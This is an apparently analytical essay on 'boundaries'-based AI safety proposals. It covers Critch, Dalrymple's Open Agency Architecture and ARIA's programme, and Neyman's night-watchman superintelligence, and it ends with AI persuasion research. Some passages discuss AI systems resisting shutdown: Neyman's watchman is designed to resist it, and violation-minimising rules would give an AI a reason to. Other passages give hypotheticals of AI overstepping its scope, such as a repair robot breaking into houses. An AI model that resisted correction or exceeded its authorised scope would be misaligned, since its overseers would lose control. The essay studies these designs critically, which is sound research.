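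The choice of formula can change the outcome. Say A and B are dividing 100 units, and each counts a unit as one point. B then alters itself so that each unit counts as ten points. If they merge by adding up points, the merged system should give B everything. If they multiply each party's gains, as Nash did, B gains nothing from the change, because every possible product is ten times larger and the largest is still at 50 units each. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician whose work Critch draws on, has observed that adding is more like having no boundary between the parties and multiplying is more like having one. Critch concludes that agents have to settle questions about boundaries before they can have a shared utility function.

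The argument about merging is the stronger of the two. Counting bits can show that information crosses a boundary, but not which information matters. A single bit can reveal whether a woman is pregnant, while a shop window gives out thousands of bits that the owner wants people to have. To tell a leak from a display, an observer has to know what the person inside would agree to share, which depends on that person's preferences.

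### Corrigibility as opening up

Critch then takes several established problems in alignment and restates them in terms of boundaries. For corrigibility he lists two requirements:

- The AI must let people reach into its workings, for example to shut it down, stop an action before it happens, or rewrite some of its code.
- The AI must not tamper with what a person perceives, does or thinks in a way that weakens their ability to decide whether to do any of this.

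Critch describes an incorrigible AI system as one that defends the boundary around its own processing too well for people to get through. A corrigible system opens up, a phrase he deliberately uses in the sense of a person lowering their defences so that others can help them change. He concludes that solving corrigibility would mean working out how and when an AI system should open its boundary.

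This restates the problem clearly but leaves most of it unsolved. Under the two requirements, people may reach into the AI's mind but the AI may not reach into theirs, and nothing in the idea of a boundary explains the difference. A defender of corrigibility could say that people built the system, that it may have dangerous flaws, or that people have more at stake, but these reasons all come from outside the theory.

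Critch sees a mirror image of corrigibility in *preference plasticity*, meaning that human preferences change and that an AI could change them. People are somewhat corrigible to one another, because they pick up the beliefs and tastes of those around them. He describes ideas and moral judgements as "sloshing around" between people, with no rule like Bayes' theorem to govern the process. He thinks this helps hold society together, because people with similar preferences get along more easily. He looks to biology for a model of how it could work well. Cells in an embryo open small channels, called gap junctions, to their neighbours, and the biologist Michael Levin has studied how these let groups of cells make decisions together and how they affect cancer. Critch hopes the way these channels open and close will help explain when people should let others change their minds. So far this is an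 analogy, and the embryo has an advantage over a society because its cells share nearly all their genes and cannot thrive if the body dies.

### The electrician and the scope of a job

Critch's most practical suggestion is *scoped consequentialism*, a compromise between choosing actions by their results (*consequentialism*) and following rules. Alignment researchers worry that consequentialist AI systems will resist being confined or corrected, but Critch thinks that an agent that only follows rules adapts too poorly to new situations. A scoped agent has a goal and a *scope*, the part of the world it is authorised to consider and use for a task. It reasons within the scope to choose actions within the scope that achieve the goal.

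People already work like this. An electrician you call to fix the wiring is supposed to get results, and can decide how to trace a fault. She isn't supposed to slip into your living room and unplug the heater, even if that would prevent electrical problems. In Critch's terms, you are the boundary between her and your home, and when you open that boundary for a repair, the repair becomes the boundary between her and the rest of your life. Suppose she makes your broken thermostat send messages to your mother from your email account. She has touched only electrical equipment, but the emails don't help with the repair. Even an email that would help, such as one asking your mother to bring wire cutters, would be wrong, because thermostats aren't supposed to send email and electricians aren't supposed to use your account.

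The scope of a job is somewhat flexible. If the electrician overhears you talking to your mother about a television series and jokes about it, she has stepped outside the job, but no sensible person would complain. Critch says it can even be somewhat comforting to see someone cross a boundary slightly and find that it is all right.

Critch thinks it is a mistake to make the scope part of the goal by subtracting points for going outside it. Suppose engineers give a repair robot 10 points for every fault it prevents and take away 50 for every unauthorised entry. The robot will break into any house where it expects this to prevent six or more faults. With a larger penalty, fewer break-ins would be worthwhile, but the robot would still consider them, and a capable system will search its options thoroughly. A scoped agent wouldn't consider breaking in. This is close to Nozick's distinction between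 a constraint on action and a goal of having fewer violations, except that a scope can also limit what the agent thinks about.

That addition causes some trouble. An electrician who smells gas should say so, although gas is outside her job, and she can do this only if she notices things beyond the wiring. An AI system whose scope kept it from considering anything outside its task could not notice harm it was about to cause. With a looser scope, the system would need good judgement about when to look beyond the task and when to act on what it sees, which depends partly on knowing what people care about. Somebody also has to write the scope. Custom settles almost all of it for a household repair, but few customs exist yet for a system that manages a company's suppliers or runs a laboratory.

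Critch uses the same approach to describe how much an AI system should do. Researchers have looked for ways to make systems stop when they have done enough and to penalise side effects, but every action has endless effects, and a formula has to specify which ones count. Critch would define "enough" as what keeps some living system going, such as enough food for a person or enough road repairs to prevent damage to cars. "Too much" often means crossing a boundary, such as by invading someone's privacy or moving money between companies' accounts without permission. In a plan for his start-up Encultured AI, quoted in the compilation, he wrote that researchers can often restate vague aims such as "minimizing side effects" more specifically as respect for boundaries.

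One of Critch's examples of going too far is destroying a beautiful park to build a road. A park has an edge but nobody inside who could consent or refuse. Whether the road violates anything depends on who may speak for the park, perhaps the city that owns it or the people who walk there, and measuring the park's edge won't settle who that is.

Critch also extends the idea to *mesa-optimizers*, trained systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from those their training was meant to give them. He notes that people make decisions with simplified pictures of the world. A manager planning next month's spending may look at one figure for the company's cash and ignore the thousands of transactions behind it, which works as long as the figure still predicts what the company can afford. An AI system that moves money in ways the figure doesn't reflect destroys the manager's ability to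 choose what happens, even if it never lies to her. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation and thinks optimizers that don't specifically respect boundaries will tend to violate them. This broadens the concept a good deal by making an AI responsible for keeping other people's ways of thinking usable.

### The conjecture that respect emerges

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch also conjectures that standard procedures for respecting boundaries tend to emerge without anyone designing them, in fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems. His example is two single-celled organisms that each open up to exchange DNA. He calls the idea speculation but thinks there is a theorem in it.

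Critch reasons that strangers can most easily agree on rules they can all express. Any creature that can learn how its surroundings work should be able to understand a rule about causes and information, whereas a rule about beauty depends on the tastes of one species. Different creatures are therefore more likely to converge on rules about causes and information as a focal point. He cites the Belmont Report as a human precedent. It sets out ethical principles for research on human subjects, and respect for people's autonomy is one of the main ones. Critch thinks of science as a kind of superhuman, non-human intelligence, and he finds the report one of the most direct statements of how such an intelligence should treat people.

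The history behind the report fits the conjecture only partly. Congress set up the commission that wrote it after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades without telling them the truth. Scientists did come to respect a boundary, but lawmakers imposed the rule from outside after a scandal. The evidence from biology is also mixed. Cells cooperate through controlled openings, but throughout the history of life, predators and parasites have lived by breaking into other organisms.

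*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a May 2023 post by another writer, tries to supply the missing argument. It begins with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You bought a computer for $1,000 two years ago and would accept between $500 and $800 for it. The buyer is willing to pay $400 to $600, and you would normally agree on about $550. But if he can tell from your face that you are already pleased, he can push the price lower. You do worse even though he has made no threat and your fallback is unchanged. This adds to Critch's account the point that a bargainer needs a boundary around her thoughts as well as her property.

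The post's next example is "angle shooting" in poker, which means using deceptive tricks such as pretending to match a bet without putting in all the chips. Honest players will leave tables that tolerate this for tables that don't, so over time the tables with good norms attract players and the others empty. Similarly, groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

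This supports norms of cooperation in general more than boundaries in particular, because a table could attract players with any rule that makes the game better for everyone. It also assumes that players can leave. People couldn't leave a planet where AI systems were breaking the rules, and a player who could take all the chips by force wouldn't need the others to stay.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch extended the conjecture to distant civilisations that never make contact. He thinks they would work out what the others accept mainly by writing out arguments and proofs about one another, which takes much less computation than simulating a civilisation that is also simulating you. A norm becomes stable if it survives reflection by those considering whether to hold it, including reflection on the fact that others are reflecting on it too. He compares this to what moral philosophers already do.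 One of his examples of a boundary norm is that aliens should get our consent in some fashion before visiting Earth. He also suggests that if someone lets you influence their beliefs, the beliefs you give them should be true and helpful.

Commenters raised serious doubts. Wei Dai pointed out that if most civilisations lose control of their AI systems, most of the parties to this silent agreement may be those systems, which makes its content harder to guess. Another commenter asked what the aliens would gain by treating humans well, since humans can contribute so little. Critch agreed with a third that existing norms of this kind are unlikely to matter in the period when humanity is most at risk from its own AI. So the extension adds very little to the case for safety, though it shows how general he thinks the principle is.

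### How Critch differs from the Foresight Institute

Critch and writers at the Foresight Institute both want people and AI systems to keep out of each other's domains except by agreement, but they disagree about where boundaries come from. For Critch, boundaries are features of living things, which observers discover and the living things themselves work to maintain. For Foresight, they are mostly something to build and defend. In *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, Duettmann expects people and AI systems to keep renegotiating the boundaries between them. The *compilation* describes Miller as thinking that safety comes from good security, not from the absence of threats. If a house had no lock, Critch could say that its walls already mark off an inside that others should respect, while Foresight would advise fitting a lock.

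Critch and Foresight also start from different tests for whether a boundary has been crossed. Critch starts with the flow of information and brings in consent when he defines respect. Foresight starts with consent, in the sense of acting on one's own internal logic. The tests often agree, but neither handles deception well. When a man types his password into a fake copy of his bank's website, the information passes through his eyes and fingers in the ordinary way, and he acts on his own reasoning. The fraud does violate Critch's norm that you should put only true and helpful beliefs into an open mind. But that norm concerns the content of a message, and measuring the flow of information can't show whether a message is true.

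Critch and Foresight differ more on shared goals. Foresight wants a framework that works whatever AI systems want. Critch thinks agents with similar preferences get along more easily, and his proposal keeps one shared value, the preservation of boundaries. He calls this "a special kind of preference", one that different agents can hold in common because they can all check whether it has been met.

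His theory is also relevant to a weakness in Foresight's plan, which depends on having many separate agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical twins are certain to make the same choice, so Critch treats them as one organism for that decision. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of one AI model that reliably make the same choices would count as a single agent, even if many companies ran them. Regulators could then better judge how widely power is spread, if someone could measure how strongly the copies' choices are correlated.

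Foresight and Critch both oppose having one actor seize control of the world to make it safe. Foresight fears that rivals would strike first. Critch objects that a *pivotal act*, a drastic unilateral step that ends the danger, would violate many boundaries. He prefers a "pivotal process" in which many institutions each play a part.

Critch doesn't claim that respect for boundaries is enough to keep people safe. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he says that we want AI to respect humanity's efforts to preserve itself and "hopefully even help us out with it", which goes beyond not crossing our boundaries. In *Acausal normalcy* he says he is not offering a comprehensive solution to AI safety. By 2024 he thought human extinction was more likely to come from an economy that gradually stops serving humans, with some humans accepting the change, than from an early AI system that escapes control.

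## Proposals for an AI that protects boundaries and does little else

An AI system that only respects boundaries does not stop people or other machines from violating them. It would not intervene if a terrorist released a virus or one country invaded another. Some researchers therefore want a very powerful system that enforces a few rules against such violations and leaves everything else to people. This is less modest than the original idea, because the system would have to be stronger than anyone it holds back.

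### The Open Agency Architecture

The most detailed plan for such a system is the *Open Agency Architecture*, which Dalrymple (davidad) sketched in December 2022. He wanted AI to help end the "acute risk period" without creating worse risks. This period is the years in which a few people or one faulty system could wreck civilisation.

An ordinary AI agent learns about the world, chooses an action and takes it, often within a single neural network, so outsiders can hardly inspect its choice before it acts. Dalrymple gives these jobs to separate parts. Some AI services help scientists write a model of how the world works, and others help people state what they want. A planner searches for a policy that does well in the model, and a checker tries to prove that the policy meets a safety specification. The people with a stake in the policy then decide together whether to use it. It acts in the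 world only after these steps, and only for a limited time. Dalrymple pointed out that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans inside a learned model of a game, could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so separating the parts need not make a system weak.

Where scientists are unsure of a probability, the model uses a range, and the proof must hold for the whole range. If a flood barrier has a 1% to 4% chance of failing each year, the checker must allow for 4%. A commenter on the draft explained the purpose with the deliberately odd task of putting two strawberries, identical cell by cell, on a plate without any other large effect on the world. A hostile AI might propose a plan with a hidden trick, but the trick should succeed in at least one of the worlds the model allows, so the plan would fail the test. The same commenter noted that this depends heavily on the ranges. They must be wide enough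 to expose tricks and narrow enough to let some useful plan through. If the model allows that any new vaccine might kill everyone who takes it, no plan to stop a pandemic with vaccines will pass.

The architecture depends on four hypotheses. The first is that scientists can build a model that covers the important dangers and that people understand as well as they understand existing science. The second is that the checking will become practical soon enough for developers to switch to this method. The third is that planners with a time limit, perhaps of some decades, will avoid locking in their own arrangements, and Dalrymple was "pretty confident" that they would. The fourth, the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions), concerns what the checker should check. The hypothesis is that keeping some humanly understandable set of features near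 zero over a finite period would very probably prevent existential catastrophe, and that technology within reach can keep them there.

One such feature might be the share of people whom somebody has injured without their consent. The hypothesis doesn't require the set to be small, although people can't understand a very large one. Dalrymple was optimistic because Critch and Garrabrant had made progress on defining boundaries formally. In a remark from the same month, which the *compilation* reproduces, he described boundaries as a tool for specifying a core safety property that would at least imply that people don't die.

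He also expected that if any of the four hypotheses was false, this would come to light before deployment, and the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible for the model and the checker, because a bad model makes wrong predictions and a slow checker never finishes. It is less plausible for the specification, because if the list of features omits some way for everyone to die, the checker can still produce a valid proof, and nothing will alert anyone to the omission.

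### What the specification leaves out

Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in 2023 after discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread it. It describes a system that keeps people's boundaries intact and deliberately does very little else for them. In a passage quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, Dalrymple said that the system would work against violence and pandemics, because a bullet and a virus come in from outside. He said it probably couldn't stop people dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and intervening would conflict with preserving it.

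Leaving out cancer makes sense if the aim is only to prevent catastrophe. Cancer kills about ten million people a year but doesn't threaten the species, and doctors can keep treating it without the AI's help. But whether a danger comes from outside the body is a poor guide to whether it threatens everyone. Famine and drought kill by depriving people of food and water. A company that bought up a region's water and stopped selling it could kill everyone there without touching them.

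Dalrymple has never relied on boundaries alone to deal with such cases. His 2022 draft also asks for a baseline of good things, such as access to enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. His August 2023 list of AI safety problems, which *Safety First* quotes, adds "a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water" to the absence of catastrophe. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an exchange with Chris Lakin, he accepted that protecting boundaries wouldn't cover clean water, clean air and a few other conditions.

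This is compatible with the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which allows any understandable set of features, but it makes boundaries only one entry on a list. Other entries can be hard to define, and air is an example. If factory smoke violates a boundary because it enters people's lungs, so does smoke from a neighbour's barbecue, and a system that prevented all such crossings would have to ban cooking outdoors. Deciding how much smoke is too much depends on what people value about clean air and barbecues. Nobody can be sure that the list is complete, either. Most people asked to list the essentials would not have thought of McCluskey's worry about the waste heat of billions of AI systems.

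In the exchange with Lakin, Dalrymple also said he wanted to use boundaries to formalise injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He borrowed these three headings from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity. An AI with a very good model of human brains might see people as predictable scenery, like the background characters in a video game. To prevent such exclusion, Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in the AI's model of the world, then defining a bargaining game in which those humans count as players. He added that he hadn't thought much about this. The system's builders would then decide that people count, which may be safest, since an AI's own view of people could change as its predictions improved.

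### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, made Dalrymple a programme director, which let him fund research towards his plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, sets out a more general version with three components: a formal safety specification, a world model, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification. Boundaries are one candidate for the specification, but the method also allows quite different ones.

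ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. The programme was meant to show that this worked, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

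By October 2026 the programme had dropped much of this. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing the necessary machine learning. In the interview ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and redirected the money mainly to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that the programme had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release AI than a general chatbot. That depended on high-risk models not becoming openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false.

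Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that help large numbers of AI agents write software with machine-checked proofs of correctness. It funds eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists another application round that closes on 31 October 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

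These tools could still help anyone who later builds Dalrymple's system. But the 2026 thesis doesn't propose specifying people's boundaries or using one system to guard the world against catastrophe. Its main work is now closer to what Miller and the Foresight Institute recommend, which is making computers that nobody can break into.

There is still almost no evidence on whether a boundary specification would work at scale, and not much at small scale either. A reviewer who returned to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* after two years complained that nobody had published even an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy version in a simple game world. The reviewer argued that if the toy was easy to build, somebody should have built it, and if it was hard, people should know that.

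### Neyman's night watchman

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, came to a similar idea by asking what people should do with AI if they manage to align it. He described it in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025), and learned only after writing the essay that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had considered something very similar in 2022, under almost the same name. Neyman imagines the United States and China racing towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. If many people have access to such systems, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only a few do, a country that is falling behind might start a nuclear war, as the Foresight Institute also fears. Neyman proposes that the leading powers build one ASI together, by treaty, and limit it to keeping the peace.

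Neyman's main example is a Russian invasion of Poland. The night watchman sees the preparations and tells Russia that the invasion will fail. He expects Russia to back off, but if it doesn't, the night watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. The night watchman would also stop genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would watch the world closely enough to notice such threats, and it would block or audit any training run that might produce a rival ASI. National police and courts would still handle one-off murders and small disputes.

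Neyman adds several duties beyond preventing violence. The night watchman should stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, since people today don't know how much they would be giving away. He compares such a claim to a treaty in 1700 in which England gave its rivals its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. The night watchman should also prevent extortion in negotiations and "lock-in", meaning arrangements that later generations can't undo, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power.

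Neyman calls the night watchman a first step because it leaves the larger decisions for later. It would let countries form a world government, as long as nobody forced them to. Neyman first tried to write something like a constitution for that government, but decided that people with much wiser AI advisers should do it. The major powers could change the night watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. It would resist any other attempt to shut it down or change its aims, so it would be much less corrigible than a system that any authorised operator can switch off.

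### Objections to the night watchman

Several commenters doubted that such a powerful system could have such a small role. To do its job, the night watchman must be able to defeat any army, oversee AI training everywhere, and conduct enough surveillance to catch a secret weapons programme. One commenter found this alarmingly close to global authoritarianism and preferred several night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Neyman mentions a variant in which a Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees the rest of the world. Either arrangement weakens the case for building a night watchman, because two comparable systems might disagree about Taiwan and have to fight or bargain over it like great powers.

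In an exchange about surveillance, one commenter suggested that an AI inspector could search widely for engineered viruses and, unlike a human inspector, have its memory wiped afterward, so that only its report on weapons left the building. Another replied that people have no reason to believe a promise that searches are only for bioweapons, and that once such searches are normal, governments will want to use them for other things. The memory wipe would help only if outsiders could verify it.

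Another objection is about what counts as violence. Neyman wants a clear rule against invasions, but a commenter asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if an oppressed region tried to secede and asked its neighbours for help. Neyman accepts that the treaty might need to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign, which he would find sad. He would settle other unclear cases with a panel of people, or by having the ASI predict what such a panel would decide. This procedure is reasonable, but it means that the night watchman enforces a political settlement between states. If the treaty included the exemption, it would not protect Taiwan's 23 million people from a Chinese invasion.

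Another commenter pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort if talks fail. Once the night watchman bans war, countries need another fallback. In Critch's terms, the ban changes everyone's disagreement point. On Earth, countries could fall back on present property rights. Space has hardly any, so the treaty would have to create some, and a country that expected to do better by racing ahead might refuse to sign. The night watchman was called a first step because it would leave decisions to later and wiser people, but the more the outcome depends on such rules, the less it can leave to them. This seems the most serious objection to Neyman's claim that his proposal locks in almost nothing.

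The plan also needs aligned AI before it can start. Some commenters thought that builders who had solved alignment might as well aim for an ASI that makes people flourish. Neyman could reply that the major powers can agree on peace much sooner than on flourishing. But the plan would leave other ways of losing control. A commenter mentioned propaganda by AI systems and a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, neither of which involves an invasion or a weapon.

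### One violation to prevent five

A night-watchman AI also needs rules for what it may do itself. Suppose a man carries a deadly virus, feels well and refuses to isolate, and five other people will catch it from him if he goes to work. He isn't attacking anyone. Locking him in his home would violate one boundary, but leaving him alone would allow five violations, because Dalrymple counts infection as crossing a boundary from outside.

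Suppose a contagious man will infect five colleagues unless an AI locks him up. If the AI's goal is to minimise the total number of boundary violations, it locks him up. Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". If the AI is absolutely forbidden to violate boundaries, it doesn't lock him up, but it can still warn his colleagues, offer them vaccines or pay him to stay at home. For a system that only respects boundaries, the question of locking him up doesn't arise, because it isn't trying to prevent the infections.

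The difference grows with the size of the threat. Suppose a city has a million homes and one of them may hide a virus that would infect ten million people worldwide. Searching every home commits a million violations, while not searching leads to an expected 10,000,000 × *p* violations, where *p* is the chance that the virus exists. The two are equal when *p* is 10%. An AI that minimises violations searches every home if it estimates the chance at 12%, and none if it estimates 8%. The residents' privacy then depends on an estimate that only the AI may be able to check. An AI under a flat prohibition searches only the homes whose owners agree, even if it is 99% sure the virus exists.

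Worse, minimising violations can favour killing everyone. Suppose each violation counts as one, and the average person suffers one a year, perhaps a theft or a shove. Eight billion people then suffer eight billion violations a year. Killing everyone adds eight billion violations once and prevents all later ones, so the total is the same after one year and lower after that. If the designers count a killing as a thousand thefts, it takes a thousand years to break even, but with any finite weight, extinction gives the lower total over a long enough future. Dalrymple's time limit helps, because a planner that counts only the next 30 years won't favour extinction as long as one killing counts for more than 30 thefts.

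His hypothesis also differs from minimising a sum because it requires every feature to stay near zero. A plan that kills everyone would fail this test however many thefts it prevented. But the test doesn't resolve the case of the infected man, where every plan leads to at least one violation, so no plan passes if a single violation is too many. The builders could respond by not deploying the system, but once it is running it has to do something, even if that means standing by.

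Dalrymple's 2022 draft touches on the issue in a footnote. For an initial period, while the AI builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, the checker would score only the effect of the AI's own actions on the features, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Whether this forbids locking the man up depends on how the checker adds up the effects. Locking him up leads to one violation instead of five, so a checker that lets harm prevented for some people offset harm to others would approve. A checker that counts only the harm would refuse because of the one violation. The footnote doesn't specify which method is meant. The same choice arises for the example specification in Ammann's thesis, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

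A flat prohibition has its own difficulties. Nearly every action carries some risk of crossing somebody's boundary, so an AI that accepts no risk can't drive a van. If designers allow a one-in-a-million risk per action, a system that takes a million such actions has about a 63% chance of causing at least one violation. If they limit the total risk instead, the system may use up its allowance and have to stop guarding people. They also have to apply the prohibition to each action as the AI chooses it, because an AI told to keep its own lifetime total of violations low might commit one today to avoid being hijacked and made to commit five next year.

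The prohibition also has to make an exception for aggressors, as Nozick's night-watchman state does, or an AI night watchman couldn't touch a gunman or destroy an invader's tanks. The table compares the three rules, assuming that the AI tries to prevent violations as far as its rule allows.

| Situation | Flat prohibition | Prohibition with an exception for aggressors | Fewest violations in total |
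|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman is about to shoot five people | Warns them and puts up a barrier | Disarms him | Disarms him |
| An infected man refuses to isolate | Offers vaccines and pays him to stay at home | Does the same | Locks him up |
| One home in a million may hide a virus | Searches only with consent | Searches the home once it knows which one | Searches every home if the risk is above 10% |
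| A company starts to train a rival ASI | Leaves the company alone | Depends on whether training counts as aggression | Breaks into its computers if it expects enough harm |

The middle rule probably comes closest to what most people expect from the police, but it needs an account of who counts as an aggressor. The table's last row shows how much depends on that account. The company hasn't yet crossed anyone's boundary, but Neyman's night watchman would stop it or insist on an audit, because a rival ASI could end the watchman's ability to protect anyone. Neyman would justify this by a treaty the major powers had agreed to in advance, although the company might never have consented.

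The choice of rule also affects whether the AI has a reason to resist being switched off. An AI that minimises violations has a strong reason, since other people would commit more of them without it, but an AI that is only prohibited from committing violations has none, because it can't commit any while it is off. Neyman gives his night watchman a duty to resist anyway, so that no single country can remove it before an invasion.

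## The case that an AI must share human values or obey humans

An AI system can follow every rule against force and trespass without caring how anyone's life goes. Critics of boundaries as a minimal target think people could die or lose control of their future without any AI system crossing a boundary. Some conclude that AI systems must share human values, and others that AI systems must obey humans.

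### An AI that stops working

A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined AI systems taking over the economy and then abandoning it, and concluded that no finite list of prohibitions would guarantee people's survival. The compiler replied that breaking a promise of support would be theft, but this works only if there was a promise and the AI broke it.

A critic can argue that an AI could cause a disaster without breaking any promise. It might, for example, supply a city's electricity under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. In the first year, 90 days is long enough for the city to restore its own supply, because the old power stations are still standing and their engineers live nearby. Forty years later the stations are gone and nobody under sixty has ever run one. If the AI then gives notice and stops supplying power after 90 days,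 it has kept to the contract, but the city has no electricity for its hospitals, water pumps or cold stores.

Human law deals with smaller versions of this. A doctor who wants to drop a patient in the middle of treatment generally has to allow time to find another doctor, and in many places a utility needs a regulator's permission to stop serving a town. Even Nozick, who rejected most positive duties, thought nobody could take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he liked. He put the same limit on an owner whose water hole became the only one because the others dried up. But he also thought that a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it cheaply wrongs nobody, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never invented it. An AI system that has replaced a city's power stations is more like the owner of the last water hole, because if the system had never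 existed, people would still have the stations and know how to run them.

A defender of boundaries can say that whoever makes others dependent owes them something. But this is a duty to provide, and respect for boundaries was attractive partly because it contained no such duties. The addition can be fairly small. If engineers estimate that the city would need 15 years to rebuild its power stations and train staff, the contract can require 15 years' notice, and nobody has to define a good life to write that clause. Timing is the hard part, because people have to insist on the clause while they can still do without the AI, and then keep some means of enforcing it. An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need the clause, and an obedient one would carry on if its operators told it to, so the critics are right on this point that respect for boundaries is not enough.

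### Air, sunlight and land

The atmosphere lies outside everyone's individual boundaries, and Dalrymple already accepts that clean air and water need conditions of their own. McCluskey's worry about waste heat points to a further problem: a rule about each agent's conduct doesn't limit the combined effect of all the agents. For example, if a river can safely absorb 1,000 kilograms of a chemical a year, regulators might allow each of the 1,000 factories beside it to release one kilogram a year. If AI systems then build 9,000 more factories and all of them obey the same limit, the river receives ten times what it can absorb. Regulators have often had decades to revise such limits, but an economy run by AI systems might outgrow them in a few years.

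The remedy is a cap on the total and some procedure for dividing it, which governments already use for sulphur and carbon emissions. This seems a good answer for the things that keep people alive, such as air that is about a fifth oxygen, temperatures within a certain range, fresh water, and sunlight for crops. Instruments can measure all of these without any theory of what people value. Some of the limits would also barely constrain an AI system. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so a system could leave the planet its full share and still collect nearly all the rest. Adding these conditions makes the target less minimal, but it is still short compared with an account of human values.

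Land is a harder case, because people can lose it through ordinary buying and selling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable while the economy as a whole gets richer. Suppose a family rents a flat for £1,000 a month, and a company offers the landlord £5,000 a month to fill the building with computers. The landlord accepts when the lease ends, and the family finds that the same thing has happened all over the city. Everybody has respected everybody else's property, since the family's boundary around the flat lasted only as long as the lease. If the family had owned the flat, it could have stayed.

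A government could reserve some land for people, or pay them enough to bid for it. Either policy requires deciding who is entitled to how much, and the theory of boundaries is little help with that because it mostly starts from what people already hold. An obedient AI might not help either, since the company that wants the building could have AI systems that do exactly what its shareholders ask.

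### Persuasion through an open channel

An AI system that respects boundaries needs people's consent for whatever it wants from them, so it has a reason to become good at obtaining it. Critch's formal measure counts only influence that bypasses the proper channels, so persuasion scores zero because people choose to read or listen to arguments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how persuasive AI systems can be. The researchers, mainly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a leading chatbot or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbots raised ratings about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic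 did. Ordinary members of the public raised them 4.7 points more, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four former world champions, 8.3.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved by one point, which could be chance. Without limits, the AI answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A persuader's share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that their partner had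 lied.

In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. So a single chat with a stranger, typically about 14 minutes long, has little lasting effect on people's opinions. That matters less when a decision is final, because an AI system that wants a farmer's land needs his agreement only until he signs. On the other hand, people give up pennies from a research bonus much more easily than a farm, and the experiments don't show that a chatbot could talk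 anyone into selling one.

The experiments also suggest a reply for defenders of boundaries. A limit on how much and how fast an AI system may write is a boundary protocol that a computer can enforce without judging whether a message is true or good for the reader. In the experiment, this limit removed the AI's whole advantage over the best human persuaders. But a slowed AI is still as persuasive as a coached champion, and an operator can give everyone in the country their own copy, available at any hour for as long as they will listen. People would also dislike the limit, since quick, full answers are much of what they want from a chatbot.

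Critch's norm, that the beliefs one puts into an open mind should be true and helpful, is more ambitious. Developers may be able to make models more truthful, because some of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Judging whether a belief is helpful requires an account of what the listener values. A salesman can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which facts to mention, and to say that he chose badly we need some idea of what the customer would have wanted to know.

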